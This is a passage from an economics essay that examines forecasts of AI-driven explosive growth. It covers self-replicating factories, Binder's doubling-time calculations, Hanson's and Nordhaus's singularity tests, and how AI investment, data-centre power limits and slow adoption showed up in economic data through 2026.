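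However, this formula has an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, so a fixed supply of laboratories can never cap research effort. At a lower elasticity it would, just as slow tasks do in the growth models. At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited thinking would raise research effort only 3.3-fold. A 600-fold increase with today's laboratories would require an elasticity above about 0.84, and spending shares do not show what the elasticity is. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try, in a footnote that credits Phil Trammell, an equation in which extra researchers run out of useful work to do in parallel. They concede that their case "no longer seems clear" with that equation.

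One reply is that investors would build more laboratories, and robots could eventually run them. Another is that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on choosing the best experiments, replace some experiments with simulations, and learn more from old data. These replies are reasonable, but they imply that the speed of research would depend on how fast things like laboratories and robots can be built.

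They also reply that slow fields matter little because overall progress is an average. Medicine could make no progress, and advances in mathematics and computer science could still bring the average up to a century's worth. This supports their claim about technology as a whole but does little to support the irrelevance argument, because a century of progress in mathematics would not improve freight transport unless it also led to a better way of supplying goods.

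### Factories that build factories

In a factory today, extra machines are of little use without extra workers to run them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to change once AI and dexterous robots can do nearly all skilled work. Robots would then mine the ore, make the parts and build new factories, which would make more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the result an industrial explosion.

In one example, an automated factory can build another in two years, and three-quarters of the factories work on making more factories. The number of factories grows by 75 percent every two years, so it doubles about every 2.5 years. In another example, a robot costs $100,000 and replaces workers who earn $50,000 a year. It works almost around the clock, so it does the work of about five people and pays for itself in under six months. This suggests that doubling times might be measured in months.

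*The industrial explosion*, by two other Forethought researchers, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages. At first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next come fully automated factories that can copy themselves about once a year. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which ordinary factories provide the means to develop assemblers that might copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar expect all of this to start later than the acceleration in AI research and to go more slowly, partly because making a robot takes longer than improving a program. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week.

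The most detailed calculation is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a physicist by training. He starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and the equipment and buildings each one held. He then assumes that robots and computers replace every worker, and calculates the maximum rate at which such an economy could reproduce its own capital, using a method John von Neumann worked out in the 1930s.

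In the central result of *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, factories that run around the clock produce $79 of new equipment a year for every $100 of equipment they have, after repairs and replacements. If all of the new equipment goes into further growth, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.79 a year and doubles in about ten and a half months. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output and would have nobody to work in the extra factories.

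Binder assumes no new science, which makes his estimate cautious in one respect. But he assumes that AI can do every job in industry and that a robot costs about $30,000. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing, the doubling time would be just over two years at the present level of factory use. If people consumed half of all output, the doubling time would be 20 months. The first doubling would take longest, because today's economy makes few robots and too few machine tools. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and then two more to double again.

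He then looks for ways to go faster. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* estimates doubling times of four to eight months using existing or past methods. Because robot labour would be so cheap, a 1947 steel mill, with many workers and few machines, would be a better model than a modern one. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* describes solar panels as thin as the plastic film that farmers lay over soil, built to last one year instead of 25. He estimates that the power system could then double in ten days to a month, though other industries might be slower.

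All these results are conditional. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, because the hardest condition to meet is that AI can do every job in industry.

### Hanson's two transitions

Robin Hanson reached even shorter doubling times without describing any machinery. His *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) divides the history of world output into hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady growth rate. The growth rate rose about 250-fold with farming and about 60-fold with industry, according to the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson suggested that machine intelligence might bring a third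 jump. If the pattern held, he wrote in a passage quoted by the economist Arnold Kling (2008), the world economy would soon double every week to every month, instead of about every 15 years.

That range is faster than his own figures imply. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks.

A larger problem is that Hanson has only two transitions to learn from. The second jump was about a quarter the size of the first. If the jumps keep shrinking at that rate, the next would be about 14-fold and the economy would double roughly once a year, close to Binder's result. With two cases, nobody can tell whether the jumps are constant, shrinking or unrelated. In the abstract of his 1998 paper, Hanson says the evidence only "weakly" suggests a new mode. He also wrote that the opening of the 2008 article, which says he expects such a change, was too bold,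 and that his last draft had said "may".

The same history can also look like one long acceleration. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay that uses estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong, lists how many years world output took to double: 1,000, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. After 1975, doubling took longer again. In the online debate *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, one participant who had modelled this history himself thought the data were so bad that mathematics might add little to ordinary argument. Open Philanthropy concludes, more modestly, that 120 years of steady growth in rich countries is too little evidence to rule out another acceleration. That seems right, but it does not tell us when one will come.

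In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) also gives a reason to doubt a sudden jump. He argues that a technology can cause explosive growth only if it improves almost every kind of capital, because otherwise the slowest-improving input limits growth. Even free electricity would have only a minor effect at first, he wrote, because consumers pay mostly for its delivery. By this test, AI could not cause explosive growth by doing only office work, but it might if it could also run mines, power plants and building sites.

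### Thirteen doublings

Suppose a fully automated industry starts at one ten-thousandth the size of world manufacturing. If the rest of manufacturing stayed the same size, the automated industry would need about 13 doublings to match it, since 13 doublings multiply its size by 8,192 and 14 by 16,384. That would take about 13 years at one doubling a year, or about 13 months at one a month.

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Time to match world manufacturing |
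|---|---|---|
| Two-year factories, three-quarters of them making more factories | 2.5 years | 33 years |
| American methods of 2017, half of output reinvested | 20 months | 22 years |
| American methods of 2017, everything reinvested | about 1 year | 13 years |
| The best existing and past methods | 4–8 months | 4–9 years |
| Hanson's extrapolation from past transitions | 1 week to 1 month | 3–13 months |

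For most of that time the industry would look unimportant. Halfway through, it would be 1 percent of the size of world manufacturing, and after ten doublings about 10 percent. An automated industry that doubled every year would have to reach one ten-thousandth the size of world manufacturing by about 2032 to match it by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

Any time needed to develop the robots and get permission to use them would add to this. If that took five years, the total would be 18 years at one doubling a year, or about six years at one a month, with the first five spent before the growth began.

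### Materials, energy and chips

The objection about mining is the easiest physical objection to answer, because mining makes up only about 1 percent of American output. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc will need two or three times as much equipment per tonne when miners turn to poorer ores. This would lower his growth rate of 0.79 a year by only about 0.02. Some rare materials could be harder to replace. A reader of the first part calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces, though manufacturers would use less as the price rose.

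The amount of copper needed to expand solar power depends heavily on the design of the equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider using solar power to raise the world's energy use a hundredfold. With present equipment, this would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times all known and estimated deposits. They hope miners could extract copper from poorer rock or engineers could replace it with other materials. Binder's thin panels and their wiring would need only about a sixth as much copper per unit of power.

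Energy is a tighter limit. Binder finds that cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown several-fold, and that burning enough coal to replace it would do enormous damage to the climate. Switching to solar or nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

Another reader suspected that advanced computer chips would be the bottleneck, perhaps after the first few doublings, because chip factories are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital his economy needs, but admitted he had not studied the question in detail. The broad categories in the tables could easily hide a shortage of one essential machine.

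### Building time and permission

Construction becomes a larger obstacle as everything else gets faster. Let r be the growth rate an economy could reach if new factories were useful as soon as their materials left the production line, and let τ be the delay before they actually start work. Binder shows that the real growth rate g satisfies

g = r · e^(−gτ)

Solving this for different delays gives the following doubling times:

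| With no delay | With a six-month delay | With a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| 1 month | 3.5 months | 8 months |
| 3 days | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |

A tenfold improvement in machinery helps much less than tenfold when each factory has to wait for approval and construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robots working day and night could finish one in three to six months. The delay would have to shrink to weeks to allow Hanson's weekly or monthly doublings.

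Binder's faster estimates leave out regulation and the backlog of orders for equipment such as transformers. He argues, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse, that permits could not hold back growth for long, because any country that waived them would soon have most of the world's industry, and others would follow out of greed or fear. The history of American construction is some evidence against this. Local rules seem to have held back building for fifty years, at considerable cost, and voters have kept them. But the cost built up slowly, and no rival was doubling its industry every year. Military competition would probably weaken many of these rules, though perhaps not the ones that apply in residential areas.

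One reader of Binder's series also wondered who would buy all these goods if output doubled every month, since nobody would want another car every other day. Others replied that governments could put any amount of industry into an arms race. That growth would be real, but it might do little to improve everyday transport.

### What living things prove

Supporters often cite nature as evidence that very short doubling times are possible. Fruit flies have brains, muscles and digestion, yet MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a population of them can double its total weight in less than a week in ideal conditions. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can do it in under 48 hours, and one species of bacterium in under ten minutes.

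These organisms show that physics allows complicated machinery to copy itself within days. They are weaker evidence about industry, because a fruit fly gets most of its complex chemicals ready-made from rotting fruit, whereas a factory has to start from ore. Duckweed is a better comparison because it grows on sunlight, air and dissolved minerals, but it doesn't produce the hot furnaces, long power lines and hard metal parts that an economy needs. Binder similarly notes that fast-growing algae cannot generate electricity or send energy over long distances. He thinks even advanced nanotechnology would take weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and send it across a country, though perhaps only days if it did everything locally.

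### Delays and ceilings

Some of these obstacles would only delay growth, while others could stop it at a certain level. If the automated industry that starts at one ten-thousandth of world manufacturing had to wait five years for its first permit, its growth would be delayed by five years. But if it relied on a material that nobody could replace, and there was only enough for a hundredfold expansion, it would stop at 1 percent of world manufacturing, however fast it had grown.

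The same obstacle can either delay growth or cap it, depending on what people invent. Binder considers an economy in which humans still have to do one task in 20. If workers move to those tasks from all the others, production can grow 20-fold, or between four and five doublings, before it runs short of people. He expects AI to learn the remaining tasks by then, in which case the shortage would cause at most a delay. If AI never learned them, production could not grow beyond 20-fold.

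The Earth sets a higher limit on growth. The blog post *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that explosive growth is impossible because energy use and waste would rise with output, even if machines became more efficient. This is a good argument against endless growth, but the limit is far above what people use today. Current energy use equals about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times current energy use. If nuclear plants supplied it instead, their heat would warm the planet almost as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide. Energy use would equal all the sunlight after about 13 doublings, so output could not double every year for much more than a decade on Earth unless each unit of output needed less energy.

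A hundredfold increase in industry would still change most people's lives if they received a good share of it, but it would not directly speed up everything on Quiggin's list. Binder accepts that human services would become expensive compared with manufactured goods, and notes that his growth rates do not depend on automating doctors or babysitters. Robots could cook, clean and drive, which would free much of the time people now spend on those tasks, but driverless cars can still get stuck in traffic. The number of people willing to cut hair would still limit how many customers could have a human barber.

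## What the economy shows while AI advances quickly

Forecasts of an industrial explosion assume an AI that can do every job in industry, and nobody had built one by late 2026. But AI had improved so quickly since 2023 that some of its economic effects should already be visible, at least in how much people spend on computing. John Quiggin proposed a test of this kind in 2005, long before the AI boom.

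### A test for cheap computers

*The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), a blog post by Quiggin, notes that computers that double in power every two years improve a thousandfold in twenty. Quiggin saw two very different possible outcomes. Computers might keep doing much the same jobs, very fast and almost free, and gradually stop adding to economic growth. Or they might take over more and more of what people do by other means, as they had already done with photography and music, and each activity they took over would then improve at the pace of computing.

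He argued that the outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, e, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. At a price p, people buy an amount proportional to p^(−e), so spending is proportional to p^(1−e), and halving the price multiplies it by 2^(e−1). As computing gets cheaper, its share of the economy grows if e is above one and shrinks if e is below one. The table starts with computing at 1 percent of the economy and holds all other spending fixed.

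| Elasticity e | Spending after one halving of the price | Spending after ten halvings | Computing's share of the economy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.41× | 32× | 24% |
| 1.1 | 1.07× | 2× | 2% |
| 1 | 1× | 1× | 1% |
| 0.9 | 0.93× | 0.5× | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.71× | 0.03× | 0.03% |

Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because growth continues at its familiar 3 percent or so only if the elasticity e is very close to one. But a small departure from one has less effect than the name suggests. With an elasticity of 1.1, twenty years of Moore's law would raise computing's share of the economy from 1 percent to 2 percent, and few people would experience that as a singularity.

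In 2005 he judged the elasticity to be "a bit greater than one, but not a lot". Information technology had taken a larger share of investment, but the part of the economy that ran mainly on it was still small. A commenter, vinc, thought the figure had to be well above one, because the world had gone from a couple of huge government machines in the 1940s to computers in cars and phones.

### Mason's objection

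JW Mason answered that argument under Quiggin's 2012 repost. He wrote that any new product starts from zero sales, so its measured elasticity will look very high. People also buy more computing for reasons other than price, but a simple estimate attributes all the growth to price. His most interesting point is about how statisticians adjust prices for quality.

In Mason's example in the comments on the John Q repost, shops sell a million computers at $1,000 each in two successive years. Statisticians judge the second year's model to be 10 percent better, so they record a price fall of about 10 percent and a 10 percent rise in the quantity of computing, which gives an elasticity of one. But buyers did nothing different, and the elasticity would have been one whatever improvement the statisticians had chosen.

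The problem is easier to see if the formula is turned around. Measuring both changes in logarithms,

e = 1 + (rise in spending) / (fall in price)

If statisticians exaggerate the fall in price, the fraction gets smaller and e moves closer to one. But e can't cross one, because whether it is above or below one depends only on whether spending rose or fell, and spending doesn't need to be adjusted for quality. Mason's objection therefore gives good reason to distrust any precise elasticity, but less reason to distrust computing's share of the economy.

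Mason's figures show that American spending on computers rose 3 percent in dollars between 2001 and 2011, while the measured quantity rose 133 percent. This implies a price elasticity of demand of 1.04. But the American economy grew by nearly half in dollars over that decade, and if spending on computers would otherwise have kept pace, the elasticity was only about 0.65. Mason concluded that computers were becoming a nearly free good and that we would not have a singularity.

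### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) asked Quiggin's question about everything Americans buy, comparing prices and spending in 89 categories from 1929 to 2012. Products whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information products did gain share, but he found no consistent sign that falling prices were the cause.

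He also showed that elastic demand alone could not cause a singularity, because it could at most raise the growth of the whole economy to that of its fastest sector. Growth without limit requires machines that substitute easily for labour in production, because the machines then help produce more machines. In his example, labour is fixed, capital becomes 10 percent more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades and becomes explosive after about 70 years.

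Nordhaus derived six signs from this model to look for in American data. Most of the data ended between 2012 and 2015. He counted growth above 20 percent a year as a singularity. In the simulation, the economy reaches that rate when about 80 percent of income goes to capital.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour | An elasticity close to one | Ambiguous |
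| Productivity growth is rising | About 1 percent a year since 2000, well below the 1950s | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by about half a point a year since 2000 | Positive, reaching 80 percent around 2100 |
| The capital stock is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio had drifted down since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a growing part of all capital | Rising, thanks mostly to software and other intellectual property | Positive, but over 100 years away |
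| Statistics are hiding rapid productivity growth | No broad sign of it outside the information industries | Negative |

In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson counted four of the six predictions as rejected. This table lists one of those four as ambiguous.

The tests are good evidence that no singularity had begun by the mid-2010s, but much weaker evidence about when one might begin. Both dates come from extending slow trends for a century, and the model doesn't include an AI that suddenly becomes able to do research. An economy could fail every test until shortly before such an AI arrived. But someone would have to build and power the machines it ran on, so investment should rise before output does.

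### The test after 2023

Investment has changed a great deal. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Private fixed investment* (2026) records what American businesses spend on computers and related equipment, at an annual rate and without adjustment for quality. Dividing this spending by GDP gives the share needed for Quiggin's test.

| Quarter | Investment in computers, $ billion a year | Share of GDP |
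|---|---|---|
| Q3 1980 | 13.5 | 0.5% |
| Q3 1990 | 36.6 | 0.6% |
| Q3 2000 | 105.8 | 1.0% |
| Q3 2005 | 83.9 | 0.6% |
| Q3 2023 | 145.6 | 0.5% |
| Q2 2026 | 406.4 | about 1.3% |

The share had been falling for five years when Quiggin put the elasticity a bit above one. Mason was right about hardware for the whole period from 2000 to 2023. The share then more than doubled in under three years and passed its dot-com peak. A broader measure, which also includes software and communications equipment, rose from 3.9 percent of GDP in late 2023 to about 4.9 percent in early 2026. Computers account for about three-quarters of that increase. According to Zacks, the broader measure also passed its 2000 record in early 2026.

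Spending on AI itself has risen even faster. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and company forecasts put it at about $755 billion for 2026. Relative to American GDP, it would grow from 0.6 percent in 2022 to 2.4 percent in 2026, though the companies also build abroad and some of the money pays for things like warehouses. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. At that rate, its yearly sales equal roughly 0.4 percent of world GDP. Much of this revenue is already counted in the capital spending above, since the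 five companies are among Nvidia's largest customers.

In a Columbia Business School slide deck, the finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh compares investment in AI with earlier booms. American railways took 2.4 percent of GDP a year from 1865 to 1890, and telecoms took 0.8 percent around 2000. He estimates 2.8 percent for AI from 2025 to 2032. A later paper of his raises this to 3.63 percent, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). Most of the AI figure is still a projection, whereas the railways were built.

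The elasticity these numbers imply depends almost entirely on the price one uses, as Mason warned. Since late 2023 the share of GDP going to computers has grown by about 37 percent a year. If the price of a given amount of computing power fell by 30 percent a year, the elasticity would be about 1.9. Computers would then take up all of GDP around 2040 if nothing changed. But buyers may care more about the price of a given level of machine intelligence. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of using a model as capable as GPT-4 fell a thousandfold in two years. With that price, the same spending implies an elasticity of 1.09.

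Neither number can be a fixed property of demand, because computing also got cheaper from 2000 to 2023, yet its share shrank. Around 2023, the range of things a computer could do changed. In Quiggin's terms, the economy looked like his first case for two decades and then began to look like his second.

### Present customers or future ones

Companies buy most of these machines to serve customers they expect to have later, so the boom could reflect hopes about computing more than current demand for it. If the $755 billion of spending in 2026 bought equipment that lasted five years, and investors wanted a 10 percent return, the equipment would have to earn about $200 billion a year after running costs. The buildings will last longer than five years, but the chips may not last that long. The spending in 2027, which Wachter and Wachter estimate at over a trillion dollars, would have to earn a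 return as well.

One analysis infers AI companies' expectations from their spending. To justify that spending, the AI sector's productivity has to jump by a factor of about 2.7. That alone would add 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030, and further jumps could add as many as 58. The method assumes that the companies are investing rationally for profit, but a company that fears falling behind its rivals could spend just as much with much lower expectations. *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, warns that the boom depends on AI firms meeting high expectations for their earnings, and that they will increasingly have to borrow to pay for it. The bulletin judges the risks to financial stability moderate so far.

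There is also decent evidence of current demand. *There's not enough AI*, a post on an investor's blog, quotes the heads of Alphabet and Amazon saying in mid-2026 that they could not meet demand. Sellers have an incentive to say this, but the post also reports that Anthropic and Google had sharply raised the prices of their best models, which they would be unlikely to do if their machines were idle. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* had predicted this pattern, with higher prices for the most capable models and ordinary users moving to smaller ones.

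Demirer and colleagues tried to measure demand directly by comparing companies that charged different prices for the same open-source model. A 1 percent lower price went with about 1.1 percent more use. Some of that extra use came from customers switching between sellers, so the elasticity for AI as a whole must be smaller, and probably below one in the short run. Yet total use was growing enormously. They suggest that firms take time to decide whether and how to use AI, so the response over several years may be much larger than the day-to-day response.

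The machines already installed seem to be in heavy use. But railway companies once laid a lot of track that never earned back its cost, and we can't tell in advance from a rising share of GDP whether customers will pay enough to keep the next two trillion dollars' worth of machines busy.

The boom also adds less to measured growth than its size suggests. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to that quarter's growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. Much of the equipment America is buying is made in Asia. Imports are subtracted because the investment figure has already counted these foreign-made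 goods, not because imports shrink the economy.

### Whether most problems resemble the weather

Quiggin gave one reason why the elasticity might settle near one. He guessed that most problems might eventually become like weather forecasting, where steady improvement takes exponentially more computation. Cheaper computing would then bring steady progress without an explosion. He admitted he still needed to work this through. In 2012 he added that a problem may have some parts that can be solved quickly and one exponentially hard part that limits progress once the others are solved.

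Weather forecasting has since become a poor example of his rule. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Forecasters had long gained about a day of useful range per decade by using ever larger supercomputers. AI models need far less computing for each forecast. In 2023, DeepMind's GraphCast predicted ten days of global weather in under a minute on one machine, which took conventional models hours on a supercomputer.

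GraphCast saves less computing than it appears to, because it learned from about four decades of past weather that conventional models had helped to reconstruct. AI can approach the limit of weather prediction with much less computing, but it has not removed that limit. Small errors in measuring today's atmosphere still grow until they overwhelm the forecast, and beyond about two weeks more computing barely helps.

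Quiggin's guess fits AI itself better. In the market that Demirer and colleagues studied, each additional point on an index of a model's intelligence was associated with a price about 4 percent higher, so ten points cost nearly 50 percent more and twenty points more than twice as much. Equal gains in ability therefore require spending to multiply, as Quiggin expected. At the same time, the price of any given level of ability was falling fast. Users have mostly used the savings to get better models instead of smaller bills, and the average price they paid per unit of text stayed about the same through 2025. If that continued, spending would grow mainly because people found more uses for AI.

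Better hurricane forecasts are also a small example of fast and slow activities working together. An extra day of warning is so valuable because people still have to leave by road.

### Proofs, programs and output per hour

AI's progress has been most dramatic in work that needs almost nothing from the physical world. In November 2026 mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A month earlier the company Axiom Math described in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* how dozens of AI agents took 24 days to turn a human proof of about 15,000 pages into a form that a computer could check.

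Software and other screen work have changed nearly as fast. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether AI agents could complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Output per hour in American business rose by 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November. That is almost exactly the average since 1947, and at the low end of the range for the past two years.

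Simple arithmetic explains part of the contrast. A proof can matter a great deal to mathematics and add nothing measurable to GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculated that software is too small a part of the economy for even enormous gains there to add much. Programmers also do more than write code. If coding takes 40 percent of a programmer's week and AI reduces that to nothing, the programmer finishes 1.67 times as much work, an example of Amdahl's law from computer design.

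Investment is similarly split. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate for the third quarter, investment in computers rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent while investment in housing fell by 3.3 percent. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) found that investment in computer and communications equipment was up 61 percent at the end of 2025, while investment in all other equipment was down 17 percent. IMF (2026) calls this a "two-speed expansion".

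Rainey writes that data centres crowded out home building. The two plausibly compete for electricians and loans, though high house prices and interest rates would hurt home building anyway. If he is right, a sector that advances quickly can slow others by outbidding them. Neither Kurzweil nor More discussed this possibility, which would leave people with more computing and fewer new homes, at least until AI made building cheaper.

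### Robots and driverless taxis

To speed up the physical economy directly, AI has to move things. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts with 96 percent success in a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines. A few years earlier, such robots mostly appeared in staged demonstrations.

Still, a 96 percent success rate means one failure in 25. A job with ten such steps in a row would succeed only two times in three unless the robot could notice and correct its mistakes. General-purpose language models do worse. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave them a simulated humanoid and ten tasks, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is remarkable for a model built mainly for text and code, but it is far from the robots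 in Damon Binder's growth calculations, which do every job in a factory.

Driverless taxis are further along. Alphabet's Waymo gave about 15 million rides in 2025, roughly three times as many as the year before. Americans make well over a hundred billion car trips a year, so this was about one trip in ten thousand. If rides kept tripling every year, driverless taxis would handle half of all American car trips within about eight years. That pace probably won't last, because companies have to build the cars, prepare each city and get permission to operate there, although they also had to do these things during the earlier triplings.

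Nordhaus points out that labour productivity doubles when an aircraft goes from two pilots to one, and becomes infinite when it goes from one to none. A driverless taxi has a similar effect on the statistics, except that people still clean, repair and remotely assist it. The passenger still takes as long to cross town, but anyone who used to drive can now read or work on the way, which makes the hour a day that people spend travelling less of a burden.

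### What data centres wait for

AI companies depend on a slow part of the economy, the construction of data centres and their power supply, although Kurzweil said in the 2002 debate that farmers who plough with oxen do not slow down chipmakers. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) calls AI's near-term economic footprint "strikingly physical". According to his slides, a 200-megawatt data centre costs $8.2 billion, of which about $5.6 billion pays for computing equipment and the remaining third for the building and its power supply. American companies plan the equivalent of a thousand such centres. Running them all at full load would use more than 40 percent of the amount of electricity the country uses now.

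The building and the power supply cost less than the chips, but the chips are useless without them. Power plants completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to delivering electricity, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found in 2025 that buyers of large transformers waited about two and a half years. If the equipment in one of these data centres lasts five years, it loses about $3 million of its value every day, even if it can't be switched on.

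With so much at stake, companies pay heavily to avoid waiting for grid power. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days, and powered many of them with gas turbines parked outside. Residents objected to the pollution and the lack of permits. The county approved 15 of the turbines in July 2025, about a year after they began running. This approach would be harder if every company tried it at once, because there is also a waiting list for turbines.

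So far, these delays support only a mild form of the bottleneck objection. Amazon's chief executive expected capacity to stay short through 2027, so slow suppliers are limiting how much AI people can use. But they have not stopped the five largest companies from planning to double their spending in a single year. Computing has probably grown more slowly than it would have with plentiful power, but still faster than almost anything else in the economy.

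### Slow adoption

If productivity grows at an ordinary rate while AI advances quickly, physical bottlenecks might not be the cause. Firms may not have learned to use the technology yet, the kind of delay More described in 2002. The economic historian Paul David documented the best-known case. American factories began to install electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants to give each machine its own motor instead of running them all from one central shaft.

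Computers followed a similar course. Companies bought many of them through the 1970s and 1980s, while American productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year. From the mid-1990s it grew by about 3 percent a year for a decade, before growth slowed again. If AI follows this pattern, we can learn little about its eventual effect from the productivity figures for 2026. Those figures might even understate its current effect, because staff produce less while they are reorganising their work around AI.

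This explanation fits some slow activities much better than others. An insurance company may need years to redesign its paperwork around AI, and then improve quickly. But restaurants and builders have had computers for forty years, long enough to learn to use them, and restaurants became only slightly more productive while builders became less productive. Needing more time is not a convincing explanation for their slow progress unless capable robots change the work itself.

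Economists cannot yet use the available figures to distinguish between the two explanations for office work, because the boom has lasted only about three years. Annual American productivity growth is often more than a percentage point above or below its average. If the typical deviation is 1.25 points, economists would need about 25 years of data to be reasonably sure that AI had raised the trend by half a point a year, and about six years for a full point. Extending a short trend can also produce impossible forecasts. AI's share of American private investment nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026, to about 14 percent, and at that pace it would pass 100 percent in 2029.

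A very large acceleration in growth would be visible in even a short series of data. Growth of 20 percent a year, Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity, would stand out in any country's accounts within a year or two. It had not appeared in US accounts as of 2026.
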